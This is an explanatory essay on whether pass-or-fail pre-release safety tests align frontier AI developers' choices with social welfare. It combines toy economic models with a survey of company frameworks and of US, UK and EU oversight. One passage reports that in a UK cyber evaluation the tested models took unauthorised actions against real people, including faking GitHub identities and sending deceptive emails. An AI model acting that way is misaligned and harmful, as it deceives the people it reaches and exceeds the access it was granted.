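# Whether all-or-nothing safety tests before release align AI developers' choices with social welfare

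## The release decision and the tests that govern it

Developers of the most capable artificial intelligence models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as the ability to break into a company's network or help someone make a biological weapon. A test is a gate if its result decides whether the developer may release the model, and the pass mark is the level of measured safety the model must reach. The case for gates is that a developer keeps most of the gain from releasing a model, while much of the possible harm would fall on people with no part in the decision. Economists call such harm a negative externality, and they generally expect a firm that does not pay for the harm it causes to cause too much of it.

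An all-or-nothing test may change that expectation. A developer facing such a test can only release the model or not; it cannot accept a little more danger for a little more profit. With only two options, a firm and a society that value them differently may still prefer the same one, as can happen with an indivisible investment such as a bridge. Whether this reasoning applies to AI models is an open question, and there appears to be no published proof of the claim in that form. Research on the economics of externalities, investment, liability and regulatory approval offers parts of an answer, as do formal models of AI release. The algebra for the simplest case is elementary and does not come from any one paper.

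### Private and social payoff

Take one developer with one finished model and two options: release it or hold it back. The developer has already spent the money for training and cannot get it back either way, so that cost plays no part in the decision. Set the value of holding back at zero for everybody and measure the release against it. Three quantities then describe the release:

- *b*, the private payoff, is what the developer gains after subtracting its own costs, such as computing power, customer support, a damaged reputation and any compensation it expects to pay.
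- *g* is what everybody else gains. A user who pays $20 a month for a service worth $50 to her adds $30 a month to *g*.
- *h*, the external harm, is the harm that falls on people other than the developer and for which the developer does not pay.

All three are expected values, because nobody knows in advance how a release will turn out. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would cost other people $50 billion adds $50 million to *h*, whether or not the disaster happens.

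The developer releases the model if *b* ≥ 0. Society wants the release if the social payoff, *b* + *g* − *h*, is at least zero. The social payoff includes *b* because the developer's owners and staff belong to society.

If a court would make the developer pay its victims *d* in compensation, the private payoff and the external harm both fall by *d*, so the social payoff of releasing this particular model does not change. But the developer now has a reason to care about that part of the harm. If it had to pay for all of the harm, its calculation would leave out only *g*.

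### Two senses of alignment

A gate can align the developer with society in two senses. Payoff alignment means the developer's payoff moves one for one with the social payoff, so a dollar of harm or benefit to anyone is also a dollar to the developer. In the two-option case, this requires *g* = *h*. Choice alignment means only that the developer picks the option society would pick, however much the two payoffs differ.

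If a model has *b* = 100, *g* = 50 and *h* = 80, in millions of dollars, the developer gains 100 from release and society gains 70. Both favour release even though their payoffs differ, so there is choice alignment without payoff alignment. If *h* rises to 200, society loses 50 from release, but the developer still releases because *b* is unchanged.

A pass-or-fail test does not seem to align a developer's payoff with society's, because it transfers no money. A developer whose model passes still earns *b*, while other people still receive *g* and bear *h*. Aligning the payoffs requires a tax, a subsidy, liability for damage or something else that changes what the developer earns.

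The claim about choices is more plausible. It rests on indivisibility, meaning that an option is available only whole or not at all. With two options, the developer's decision depends only on whether *b* is above or below zero, so a large gap between private and social payoff can leave the decision unchanged. With a divisible quantity, which the developer can adjust in amounts as small as it likes, it keeps going until the next small step would bring it more loss than gain, so any harm it leaves out changes where it stops. Indivisibility alone might therefore secure choice alignment in some cases, but it cannot secure payoff alignment in general.

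With a gate, the developer releases only if *b* ≥ 0 and the model passes. A perfect gate, which passes exactly those models whose social payoff is at least zero, would stop the model with *h* = 200. A model with *b* = −5, *g* = 40 and *h* = 10 would pass and is worth 25 to society, but the developer would still have no reason to release it, because *b* is negative and a gate can only block releases.

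### Three arrangements that go by the name of gate

The algebra assumes that a model that fails the test stays unreleased, but many existing tests do not guarantee this. Some are rules that the company writes, applies and can change itself. In others, an outside body examines the model and reports its findings, but the company still decides whether to release it. Only a legal power to block release removes the company's option to release a model that fails.

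To express the difference in the same notation, let *p* be the loss of customers, staff, reputation and government goodwill that a developer suffers by releasing a model that failed a test. If nobody can block the release, the developer goes ahead whenever *b* ≥ *p*. A test without a veto is therefore closer to a penalty than to a gate in the strict sense, and its strength depends on the size of *p*.

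### Company rules

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for handling dangerous capabilities. If a model crosses a threshold in one of these frameworks, it needs stronger safeguards, but the company can usually still release it once it judges the safeguards sufficient. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, of twelve published safety policies. Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

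The thresholds differ a good deal. Anterola and colleagues compared the wording of the three companies' policies on cyberattacks as of July 2026. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two levels. A model reaches "High" if, for instance, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the outcome, namely whether the model gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic, which rewrote its policy in February 2026, has no cyber threshold. Outsiders also struggle to check whether a model has crossed a threshold, because companies often rely on internal tests they do not share.

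In all three cases the company decides. The organisation also decides under the voluntary practices that three US agencies issued on 16 October 2026 for organisations that train or evaluate autonomous AI systems. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the agencies recommend a structured risk assessment before training runs, evaluations and deployments, and advise organisations to start or resume only when their own leadership is satisfied.

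On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which adds outside scrutiny to company rules without replacing them. The signatories promised internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee it all. The accord is not a law, and it does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended, not whether a given model may be released. The signatories left open the possibility of binding rules, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*,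 2026).

Much of this has yet to happen. After a meeting on 3 December 2026, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### Outside evaluation without a veto

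Governments also test models themselves. In the United States, the basis for this testing is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In it, Trump instructed several agencies to develop a classified method for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and under section 3(c) the order cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance.

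Officials presented the resulting framework to a group of companies in August 2026 but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it covers closed models that show state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told the publication that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Models with open weights, whose files anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework. A secret pass mark is a problem for the claim that such tests align developers' choices with social welfare, because developers can hardly plan their safety work around a standard they don't know. The companies at the briefing may know more about it than the public does.

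The framework was still unpublished in October, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described it as a de facto licensing system. The description makes sense in terms of *p*, because a voluntary review can bind in practice if companies have enough to fear from the government behind it when they decline the review or ignore its result. There is some evidence of such influence in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, which reports that OpenAI put off the full public launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. It is hard to tell how effective this influence would be against a company determined to release.

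The Commerce Department's testing division, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart has. In November 2026 the center lacked a permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is a government research body, not a regulator. In July 2026 it ran cybersecurity evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nolan reported 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities on GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, so the results show what the models can do under test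 conditions, not how often customers will see such behaviour. An evaluation like this can act as a gate on release only if it has a pass mark and someone has the power to enforce it.

### Legal power to block a release

The idea of a full release gate predates these arrangements. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described "release gate regulation" as the last of several steps. Companies first share the results of their own safety tests, independent bodies then run their own, and eventually a regulator uses that evidence to decide whether to authorise deployment.

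No federal law in the United States sets up such a regulator, but the government used export controls to stop a release in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Any foreign person, inside or outside the country, would have needed an export licence to use them, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). The order also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. To be sure of complying, the company cut off all users, as Engadget reported in *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models.

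This was a strong veto, but an unusual gate, because it came after the launch and the company had no published pass mark to meet. The company and the department settled the outcome through talks. A developer that expects this sort of intervention will take the government's wishes into account, but it faces something closer to a negotiation than a test.

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful models to carry out safety testing and report incidents, as Hürriyet Daily News noted in *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93 it can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and under Article 101 it can fine a developer that fails to comply. However, the Act does not require each model to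 pass a test or get the Commission's approval before release.

Several American states have passed laws for frontier models, the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, according to Anterola and colleagues. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The duty to mitigate falls on the company, unlike a permit, which an official grants before release. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's April 2026 article *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has its own frontier safety law, SB 315.

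Two bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trahan's office told Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026) that the act would also bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) report that Trahan has since been reworking the bill to override only state laws that are less strict.

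The other bill, the American AI Security Act, comes closest to the simple model's gate. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November 2026. Under the bill, as described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days to examine the model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could generally deploy it only if it carried out the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The bill was in committee in November, so as of early December 2026 the requirement is not in force.

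### A yes-or-no verdict on quantities that vary smoothly

In all of these arrangements, a model either passes or fails and an authority either blocks it or does not, even though the quantities these verdicts are based on vary by degree.

The expected harm from a model can increase gradually with its capability, without any point at which a safe model becomes dangerous. Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected yearly harm from a type of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attempts, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success. They attribute to AI only the increase over the harm that attackers would cause without it. An attack has several phases and succeeds only if every phase does, so its probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each phase. If a model has an 80 percent chance of completing each phase of a ten-phase attack, it completes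 about 11 percent of attacks. Raising that chance to 85 percent raises the share to about 20 percent, which nearly doubles the expected harm.

Developers can also choose how much access to give. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by a factor that depends on the conditions of release. They set it at 1 for a model that the public can use through the company's servers and below 1 where the company restricts access, and they allow it to exceed 1 for open weights, since users can then remove the safeguards. They stress that their values are illustrative assumptions, but the factor still matters for a model with only two options, release or no release, because the social payoff can depend on the type of release. Public release of the earlier example model, with *b* = 100, *g* = 50 and *h* = 200, has a social payoff of −50. If the company instead released it only to a small group of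 vetted users, and *b* fell to 40, *g* to 20 and the factor to 0.2, external harm would be 40 and the social payoff would be +20.

A developer also chooses its safety effort, meaning the money, time or performance it gives up to make a model less harmful. It can train the model longer to refuse dangerous requests, set its filters more strictly, or test for another week. The simple case leaves this out because it starts from a finished model. In practice, a developer whose model fails can work on it and try again, and Belfield expected that a regulator that was not satisfied could ask for more tests, more safeguards or further training. The length of a government review is adjustable too. Hürriyet Daily News reported that an early draft of the June executive order provided for up to 90 days, companies pushed for 14, and the final text has 30.

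A pass mark reduces these gradations to pass or fail. Two models just on either side of it carry almost the same expected harm, but only one can be released. All models that pass are treated the same, even if one far exceeds the mark and another barely reaches it. Residual harm, the external harm that remains after a model has met the pass mark, can therefore differ widely between models that pass, and the developer still does not bear it.

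The indivisibility in the claim is unusual because it comes from the rule. A bridge is indivisible without any regulation, since half a bridge carries no traffic. An AI model can be made slightly more capable, slightly safer or available to a few more users, but the rule forces a yes-or-no decision on each version of the model and each form of release.

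## Why a choice that cannot be divided may be efficient although the payoffs differ

A rule that leaves a developer only two options makes it easier for the developer's best choice to also be the best one for society. The two differ only if the net effect on everybody else, *g* − *h*, has the opposite sign to *b* and is larger in size. A developer that stands to gain 100 from a release therefore makes the right choice unless the release leaves other people worse off by more than 100.

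The developer and society make the same choice if they face the same two options, each prefers the option with the higher payoff, and the effect on other people is never large enough to reverse the sign of the payoff. But indivisibility guarantees only that there are two options. It does not limit the harm a release can do, so somebody has to show separately that the harm is small enough.

A developer's choice is harder to align with society's when it is divisible. A developer that can choose any number of users chooses the socially best number only if the last user has no net effect on other people. If the last user causes any net harm, the developer has chosen too many. Serving slightly fewer users would barely reduce the developer's payoff, which is flat at its maximum, but it would reduce the harm to other people in proportion to the number of users removed.

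This reasoning applies to an interior choice, between the smallest and largest possible amounts. If the payoff keeps rising until the developer runs out of computing power, the developer chooses the maximum, and society may want the maximum too. A divisible choice can also be efficient if the harm does not depend on the scale. Suppose any release causes a leak that does damage of 6, and the developer gains 10 at its preferred scale. The gain exceeds the damage, and extra users do not add to the damage, so the developer picks the scale society would pick.

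### Externalities that leave the efficient choice unchanged

The idea that an external harm may be no reason to change anything goes back at least to *Externality* (Buchanan and Stubblebine, 1962). It calls an externality Pareto-relevant if changing the activity could make somebody better off and nobody worse off, once those who gain have compensated those who lose. Otherwise the externality is Pareto-irrelevant, even though somebody still suffers from it. *Anatomy of market failure II*, an essay on the article, quotes its statement that external effects "may remain even in full Pareto equilibrium", a state in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

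The blog post *Externalities primer* (2012) gives an example of a yes-or-no choice. A man's T-shirt bothers another person, who would value its absence at $20, but changing it would cost the wearer $100. Keeping it on is efficient, and he would do so even if he ignored the other person, because his private payoff of $100 remains positive after the $20 harm is subtracted.

External benefits work the same way. In the essay's example, a keen gardener has already planted so many flowers that a neighbour's offer of $20 would not persuade her to plant more. If the neighbour pays anyway, the garden stays the same. Likewise, if a developer would release a model with or without a tax equal to *h*, and the release would benefit society overall, the tax only transfers money. It may still be fair to make the developer pay, but efficiency doesn't require it for this one decision.

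The 1962 article was part of a dispute about government intervention. Marciano (2010), in *Why markets do not fail*, groups it with Ronald Coase's "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960) as a challenge to the economist Arthur Cecil Pigou, whose work had led many economists to see externalities as a reason for state intervention. Buchanan believed that people would often deal with external effects through voluntary arrangements. For instance, if the other person would pay up to $120 to avoid seeing the T-shirt, she could pay the wearer $110 to change it. It is hard to see how this would work for the release of an AI model, because the possible victims may number in the millions and do not know who they are. They can't easily pay a developer to hold a model back, so private bargaining probably offers little protection where the harm is large enough to matter.

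Tisdell (2003), in *Notes on Market Failure and the Paretian (Kaldor-Hicks) Relevance and Irrelevance*, discusses inframarginal harm, such as the damage from the leak, which an activity causes as a whole but which a small change in the activity would not affect. Tisdell considers such harm often irrelevant to policy, with at least two exceptions. First, the total harm may be so great that the activity should stop altogether. If the leak did 12 of damage instead of 6, society would want no release at any scale, even though each extra user would still add no harm. Second, another available technique may do less harm and be better for society overall.

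Olson and Zeckhauser (1970), in *The Efficient Production of External Economies*, had already stressed the choice of technique. They were answering James Buchanan and Milton Kafoglis, who had described a case in which people deciding independently bought as many immunisation shots as an ideal collective plan would provide. In that case, person B's shots protect both B and person A, while A's shots protect only A. Deciding independently, B buys only the shots he wants for his own protection and A buys the rest. Under the ideal plan, A pays B to have more shots and has fewer himself. The total number of shots is the same, which hid the fact that A was getting too many and B too few. The ideal plan produces more immunity because more of the shots protect two people.

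Olson and Zeckhauser extended the argument to external harm. Firms that decide independently will produce too much of a harmful good and will also tend to limit the damage inefficiently. This is a problem for the claim about AI releases, because a developer and society can agree that a model should be released but disagree about how. Suppose the developer gains 10 by releasing a model without a filter and 9 by releasing it with one, and external harm is 6 without the filter and 1 with it. Either release is better than none, but the developer will leave the filter out even though society would gain 8 with it and only 4 without it.

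They also pointed out that victims can sometimes reduce harm more cheaply than the firm that causes it, for example by moving away. If the firm must compensate them in full, the victims have no reason to do so. Making a developer pay for all the harm it causes would bring its payoff closer to society's, but a company that could be attacked, for example, might then have less incentive to repair its own software beforehand.

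### An investor who keeps part of the value

Research on the hold-up problem compares divisible and indivisible choices more directly. Once a supplier has paid for a machine to make parts for one customer, that customer can bargain for a lower price, leaving the supplier with only part of the value it created. Baldenius, Reichelstein and Sahay, in *Negotiated versus Cost-Based Transfer Pricing*, describe the same problem inside a company. If two divisions share the gains from trading with each other but each bears the full cost of its own investments, they will invest too little. The mathematics is the same as for a developer that ignores harm, except that the externality is a benefit to the partner, so the investor does too little rather than too much.

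Suppose an investor pays the full cost of an indivisible project worth 100 and keeps 60 percent of its value. The investor goes ahead if the project costs no more than 60. The project benefits society at any cost below 100, so the investor makes the wrong choice only if the cost is between 60 and 100. At a cost of 40, the investor gains 20 and society gains 60, so both are better off with the project.

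Now suppose the investor can spend any amount *x*, and the value is 20√*x*. Society's surplus is 20√*x* − *x*, which peaks at 100 when *x* = 100. The investor instead maximises 12√*x* − *x* and spends only 36, which produces a value of 120 and a surplus of 84. This investment is always too small, whereas the error with the indivisible project depends on the cost.

Even so, indivisible projects do not necessarily lose less value on average than divisible ones. Suppose the cost of the project worth 100 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the investor took the project whenever it was worthwhile, the average surplus would be 50. Because the investor refuses it when it costs more than 60, the average surplus is 42, or 84 percent of what is possible. The divisible investment also yields 84 percent. This match depends on the assumption about costs. More generally, though, an investor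 who always errs a little may lose no more than one who is usually right but sometimes turns down a good project.

Indivisibility can help by removing the option the investor would otherwise have chosen. If the investor with the value function 20√*x* could spend only 0 or 100, it would spend 100, because that would bring in 120, a profit of 20. The surplus would then rise from 84 to 100. The investor would accept any fixed amount up to 144, but if the only alternative to zero were 150, it would spend nothing and the whole surplus would be lost. A rule-maker who wants to use indivisibility therefore needs to know a good deal about costs and benefits. These figures are illustrations, not published estimates.

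Che and Sákovics (2019), in *To trade, or not to trade, that is the question*, distinguish the intensive margin, where a party decides how much to invest, from the extensive margin, where the parties decide whether to trade at all. Their model has a yes-or-no investment. In its simplest version, the parties bargain once, split the gains equally and get nothing if they fail to agree. The investor invests only if half of the extra return covers the cost, so they would wrongly refuse an investment that adds 100 and costs between 50 and 100.

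Most of their paper is about negotiations that can continue while investment is still possible, where investing gradually can ease the hold-up problem. If talks are unlikely to break down, the main obstacle may be that one party prefers no deal to an efficient one. A contract that lowers the parties' combined payoff from no deal can then secure the investment, even if it does not increase the reward for investing. This fits the reasoning about signs, since a contract can correct a yes-or-no decision by making one option unattractive enough, without getting the marginal payoffs right.

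Divisible investments can also be efficient. Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite (2000), in *Efficient Non-Contractible Investments in a Finite Economy*, studied investors who can choose among several partners. They found conditions under which each investor receives the whole change in social surplus that its investment causes. This payoff alignment works whether or not the investment is divisible. But they found that some natural ways of bargaining lead to too much or too little investment.

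In *The hold-up problem with flexible unobservable investments*, Krähmer (2024) studies a buyer who can secretly choose how to invest. The seller has all the bargaining power but cannot see how much the product is worth to the buyer, so the buyer can keep some of the gain. If investment costs are strictly convex, total welfare is higher than when the seller can observe the buyer's valuation. For some kinds of cost, the outcome may be efficient.

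The number of people who decide also matters. *Responsibility Centers, Decision Rights, and Synergies* (Baldenius and Michaeli, 2018) models two managers who share the surplus from a joint project equally, and two investments that each make the other more valuable. The firm should let one manager decide on both investments if they are divisible, but if they are indivisible and the two divisions face similar levels of risk, it is usually better to let each manager decide on one.

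A version of their model without risk shows why. Suppose the surplus is 0.5 without investment, 2 with one investment and 4.5 with two. A single manager who pays for both investments sees his half of the surplus rise from 0.25 to 2.25, so he makes both only if each costs no more than 1. If there are two managers and one expects the other to invest, his own investment raises his half from 1 to 2.25, so he will pay up to 1.25. For costs between 1 and 1.25, only having two managers can produce both investments, which society wants at any cost up to 2 each. This works because each manager's decision determines whether a large part of the surplus is created. However, neither may invest if each expects the other not to, although both would be better off if they both invested.

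### When each contributor can be decisive

The same effect is central to the theory of threshold public goods. People benefit from a public good whether or not they have paid for it, so each has a reason to let others pay. A threshold public good is provided only if contributions reach a certain total. *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) models a group in which each person either makes a fixed contribution or gives nothing, and the group gets the good if enough people contribute. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that it is an equilibrium for the efficient number of people to contribute, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. This holds whether or not contributions are refunded when the group falls short.

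In *Provision of Public Goods*, Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) let people contribute any amount towards a streetlight, with a full refund if the total was too low. In one of their examples, rescaled here, the streetlight costs 100 and each of two residents values it at 60. If both offer 50, neither has a reason to offer less, because offering even one unit less would leave the total short. That resident would save 50 but lose a light worth 60.

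There is also an equilibrium in which both offer nothing, since neither would pay 100 alone. Bagnoli and Lipman rule it out by assuming that people don't make pointless offers and consider that others may make small mistakes. Nobody has a reason to offer more than 60, so each resident can work out that an offer below 40 could never get the streetlight built, while a higher offer might and carries no risk, because of the refund. Once both offer more than 40, either would gain by covering any shortfall. All the remaining equilibria are efficient, and if the residents together value the light at less than its cost, they do not get it.

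The result depends on the choice being only between no light and one. Bagnoli and Lipman show this by adding a second streetlight. Two residents each value the first light at 100 and the second at 70. One light costs 100 and two cost 230, so the second is worth 140 to them together and costs 130. To pay for both lights, at least one resident must offer 115 or more. That resident can save 100 by cutting the offer and lose only the second light, which is worth 70 to them, so the simple contribution game no longer leads to the efficient outcome.

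They restored efficiency with a game in several rounds, in which the residents pay for one more light at a time and stop if they don't raise enough for the next one. This works as long as each round adds a definite amount of the public good, however small, but it fails if the good is perfectly divisible. At the efficient level, one more dollar's worth of the good gives the residents a combined benefit of one dollar, so each resident gets less than a dollar of benefit and would rather keep the dollar.

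A yes-or-no choice is not necessarily efficient. *Binary participation and incremental provision of public goods* models people who either take part or stay out, with each participant adding less to the good than the one before. It treats this as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each person is better off staying out even though all would gain if everyone took part. For instance, if taking part costs 10 and gives each of ten people, including the participant, a benefit of 3, the participant loses 7 while the group gains 20. The choice is inefficient because the private and social payoffs have opposite signs.

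The result is fragile even with a real threshold. Bagnoli and Lipman assumed that everybody knows what the light costs and how much the others value it, although they argued that slight uncertainty about people's preferences would not change much for a single light. Uncertainty about the cost can be more damaging. According to *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost*, it often leads people to provide too little of the good in every equilibrium, and for some probability distributions arbitrarily little uncertainty is enough.

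Applying these results directly to the release of an AI model would be a stretch. The residents who pay for the streetlight also enjoy it, so each decisive contributor compares their own cost with their own benefit. The people a model might harm take no part in the developer's decision, and being decisive gives the developer no reason to consider them. The effect of a large loss after a small saving may still carry over, because a developer that cuts its safety effort just enough to miss a pass mark loses the whole release.

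### Releasing a model at any scale or not at all

Like the earlier arithmetic, this example is an illustration and does not come from the literature. A developer can release its model at any scale *x* from 0 (nobody gets it) to 1 (everybody who wants it does). Its gain is 20*x* − 10*x*², which rises to 10 at full scale, with each additional user adding less than the one before. External harm is *hx*, where *h* is the harm at full scale and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. Other people gain nothing, so the social payoff is 20*x* − 10*x*² − *hx*. The benchmark for the developer's choice is the choice of a planner who knows *h* and acts on society's behalf.

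The developer always picks *x* = 1, because *h* does not affect its gain. The planner picks *x* = 1 − *h*/20, which is 0.7 if *h* = 6. The two choices match only if *h* is zero. Even a small reduction in scale would usually be worthwhile. With *h* = 6, going from full scale to 0.9 would reduce the developer's gain by 0.1 and the harm to other people by 0.6.

If the only scales available are 0 and 1, the planner releases whenever *h* is at most 10, which happens in five cases out of six. The developer always releases, so the two now agree in five cases out of six instead of almost never.

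| Scales allowed | How often the choices agree | Average social payoff if the developer chooses | Average social payoff if the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1 | Almost never | 4 | 5.2 |
| Only 0 or 1 | Five times in six | 4 | 4.17 |
| Only 0 or 0.7 | Always | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Society gains nothing from the developer and the planner agreeing more often. The developer releases at full scale under either rule, so the average social payoff is 10 − 6 = 4 in both cases. The planner now agrees with the developer more often only because the rule removes the partial releases the planner would have preferred. The gap between what the developer achieves and the best available outcome shrinks from 1.2 to 0.17, but only because the best available outcome is worse. Judging the rule by either the rate of agreement or the size of this gap would therefore overstate its benefit.

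A choice between 0 and 0.7 does improve the outcome. The developer gains 9.1 by releasing at 0.7, and the planner would always release too, because the harm at that scale is at most 8.4. The average social payoff rises to 4.9. But a cap of 0.7 would do just as well, because a developer free to choose any scale up to the cap would choose 0.7. The improvement comes from preventing the full release. As with the investor who could spend only 0 or 100, the outcome depends on which options remain, and someone with a reasonable idea of the average harm has to choose them.

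### Rare catastrophes

The rate of agreement is even less informative if the harm is usually small but occasionally very large. Suppose a release brings the developer 10, and the external harm is 2 in 99 cases out of 100 and 2,000 in the other. A planner who knew the harm in advance would release in the 99 cases and refuse in the other. The developer releases in all 100, so the two agree 99 percent of the time. Yet the average social payoff of always releasing is 10 − 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 2,000 = −11.98.

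Never releasing a model would match the planner's choice in only one case in 100, but society would be better off than if every model were released, because the average payoff would be zero rather than negative. The figure of 99 percent depends on the planner knowing which release will end in disaster. If nobody can tell, every release has an expected harm of 21.98 against a gain of 10, so the planner would refuse them all and the developer would be wrong every time. A test that reliably identified the one dangerous case would be very valuable, since blocking it and allowing the other 99 would yield 7.92 on average.

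The average loss compared with an informed planner is the share of cases in which the choices differ, multiplied by the average stake in those cases. In the example with scales of 0 and 1, the choices differ in one case out of six and the average stake is 1, so the loss is 0.17. With the rare catastrophe, they differ in only one case out of 100, but the stake is 1,990, so the loss is 19.9. For a given private gain, the models that a developer wrongly releases when it ignores external harm are those that do the most net harm to others, because only their harm outweighs the gain.

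An all-or-nothing choice may therefore be good enough where the worst plausible harm is not much larger than the developer's potential gain. For models that could cause harm hundreds of times larger than that gain, the case for a safety test before release depends on whether the test can identify the dangerous ones, because the yes-or-no form of the decision does little to prevent their release.

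## How a pass mark changes safety effort

A developer that knows about a test in advance can make its model safer before the test. Developers can spend any amount on safety, so one that does not pay for external harm would normally spend too little. A pass mark can correct this even if the developer still pays nothing for the harm. The example below assumes an exact test, which always measures a model's safety correctly. The numbers are invented, but economists have published closely related arguments about accident law and product certificates.

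Let *s* be the developer's safety effort, on a scale from 0 to 4. Effort costs the developer *s*²/2, so each further unit costs more than the one before. Expected external harm is 12 − 3*s*, so each unit of effort reduces it by 3. Revenue, *r*, is what the developer earns from a release after paying every cost except safety effort, so its private payoff is *r* − *s*²/2. For now, nobody else gains from the release. Costs, harm, revenue and payoffs are in millions of dollars.

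The best level of effort for society minimizes the sum of the cost of effort and the harm. Raising effort slightly from level *s* costs *s* per unit and prevents 3 of harm per unit, so the best level is 3. That effort costs 4.5 and leaves harm of 3, for a total of 7.5. Without a test, the developer would make no effort and leave harm of 12.

### Comply or abandon

Suppose the developer may release its model only if its safety effort reaches a pass mark *m*. Effort below *m* costs money and earns nothing. Effort of exactly *m* yields a payoff of *r* − *m*²/2, and any further effort adds cost but no revenue. The developer therefore meets the mark exactly if *r* is at least *m*²/2, and otherwise spends nothing on safety and abandons the release.

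The jump in revenue at the pass mark gives a developer a strong incentive to reach it. With revenue of 10 and a mark of 3, the developer makes a profit of 5.5. Cutting effort to 2.9 would save it about 0.3 but lose it the whole revenue of 10. A mark of 3 therefore leads every developer that releases a model to choose the best level of effort, even though none of them pays for any harm.

*Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (Xiao, 2024) proves a similar result for people or firms that choose the quality of their work and receive a rating for it. If several levels of quality earn the same rating, they choose the lowest one. The result requires that effort determines quality exactly. If luck also affects quality, or the test is noisy, a developer may aim above the pass mark to reduce the risk of failing.

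A developer may also have its own reasons to work on safety. If the damage to its reputation were a third of the harm to others, each unit of effort would save it 1, and it would choose an effort of 1 without any test. A pass mark of 3 would still raise its effort, but a mark below 1 would have no effect.

If the regulator sets the mark at 2 or 4, the sum of cost and harm is 8 instead of 7.5. To find the right mark, the regulator must know how much harm a little more effort would prevent and what that effort would cost. It cannot learn this by watching whether developers comply, because a developer with revenue of 10 would meet any mark from 0 to 4.

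### The right effort and too many releases

With a pass mark of 3, the developer releases its model whenever revenue reaches 4.5. Release benefits society only when revenue exceeds 7.5, because society also bears the residual harm of 3. At revenue of 5, for example, the developer gains 0.5 by releasing and other people lose 3, so society loses 2.5 overall.

The gate therefore aligns the developer's safety effort with society's interest but leaves the release decision misaligned. This is awkward for the claim about all-or-nothing tests, because release is the yes-or-no choice they were supposed to align. The gate still does a lot of good, because without it the developer would release an unsafe model at any positive revenue, while society would want that model released only if revenue were at least 12.

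The gap between 4.5 and 7.5 equals the residual harm, which can be large even if the mark is right. If harm were 20 − 3*s*, the best effort would still be 3, because each unit would still prevent 3 of harm. But residual harm would be 11, so society would want the model released only if revenue were at least 15.5, while the developer would still release it at 4.5 or more. Whether a model should be released depends on how much harm remains, so a regulator that knows only how much harm further effort would prevent can set the right mark and still let through models that do more harm than good.

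A perfect gate would also need to account for revenue. Two models with the same residual harm of 3 may be worth 5 and 50 to their developers, and no safety test can distinguish between them.

### Charges, stricter marks and benefits to users

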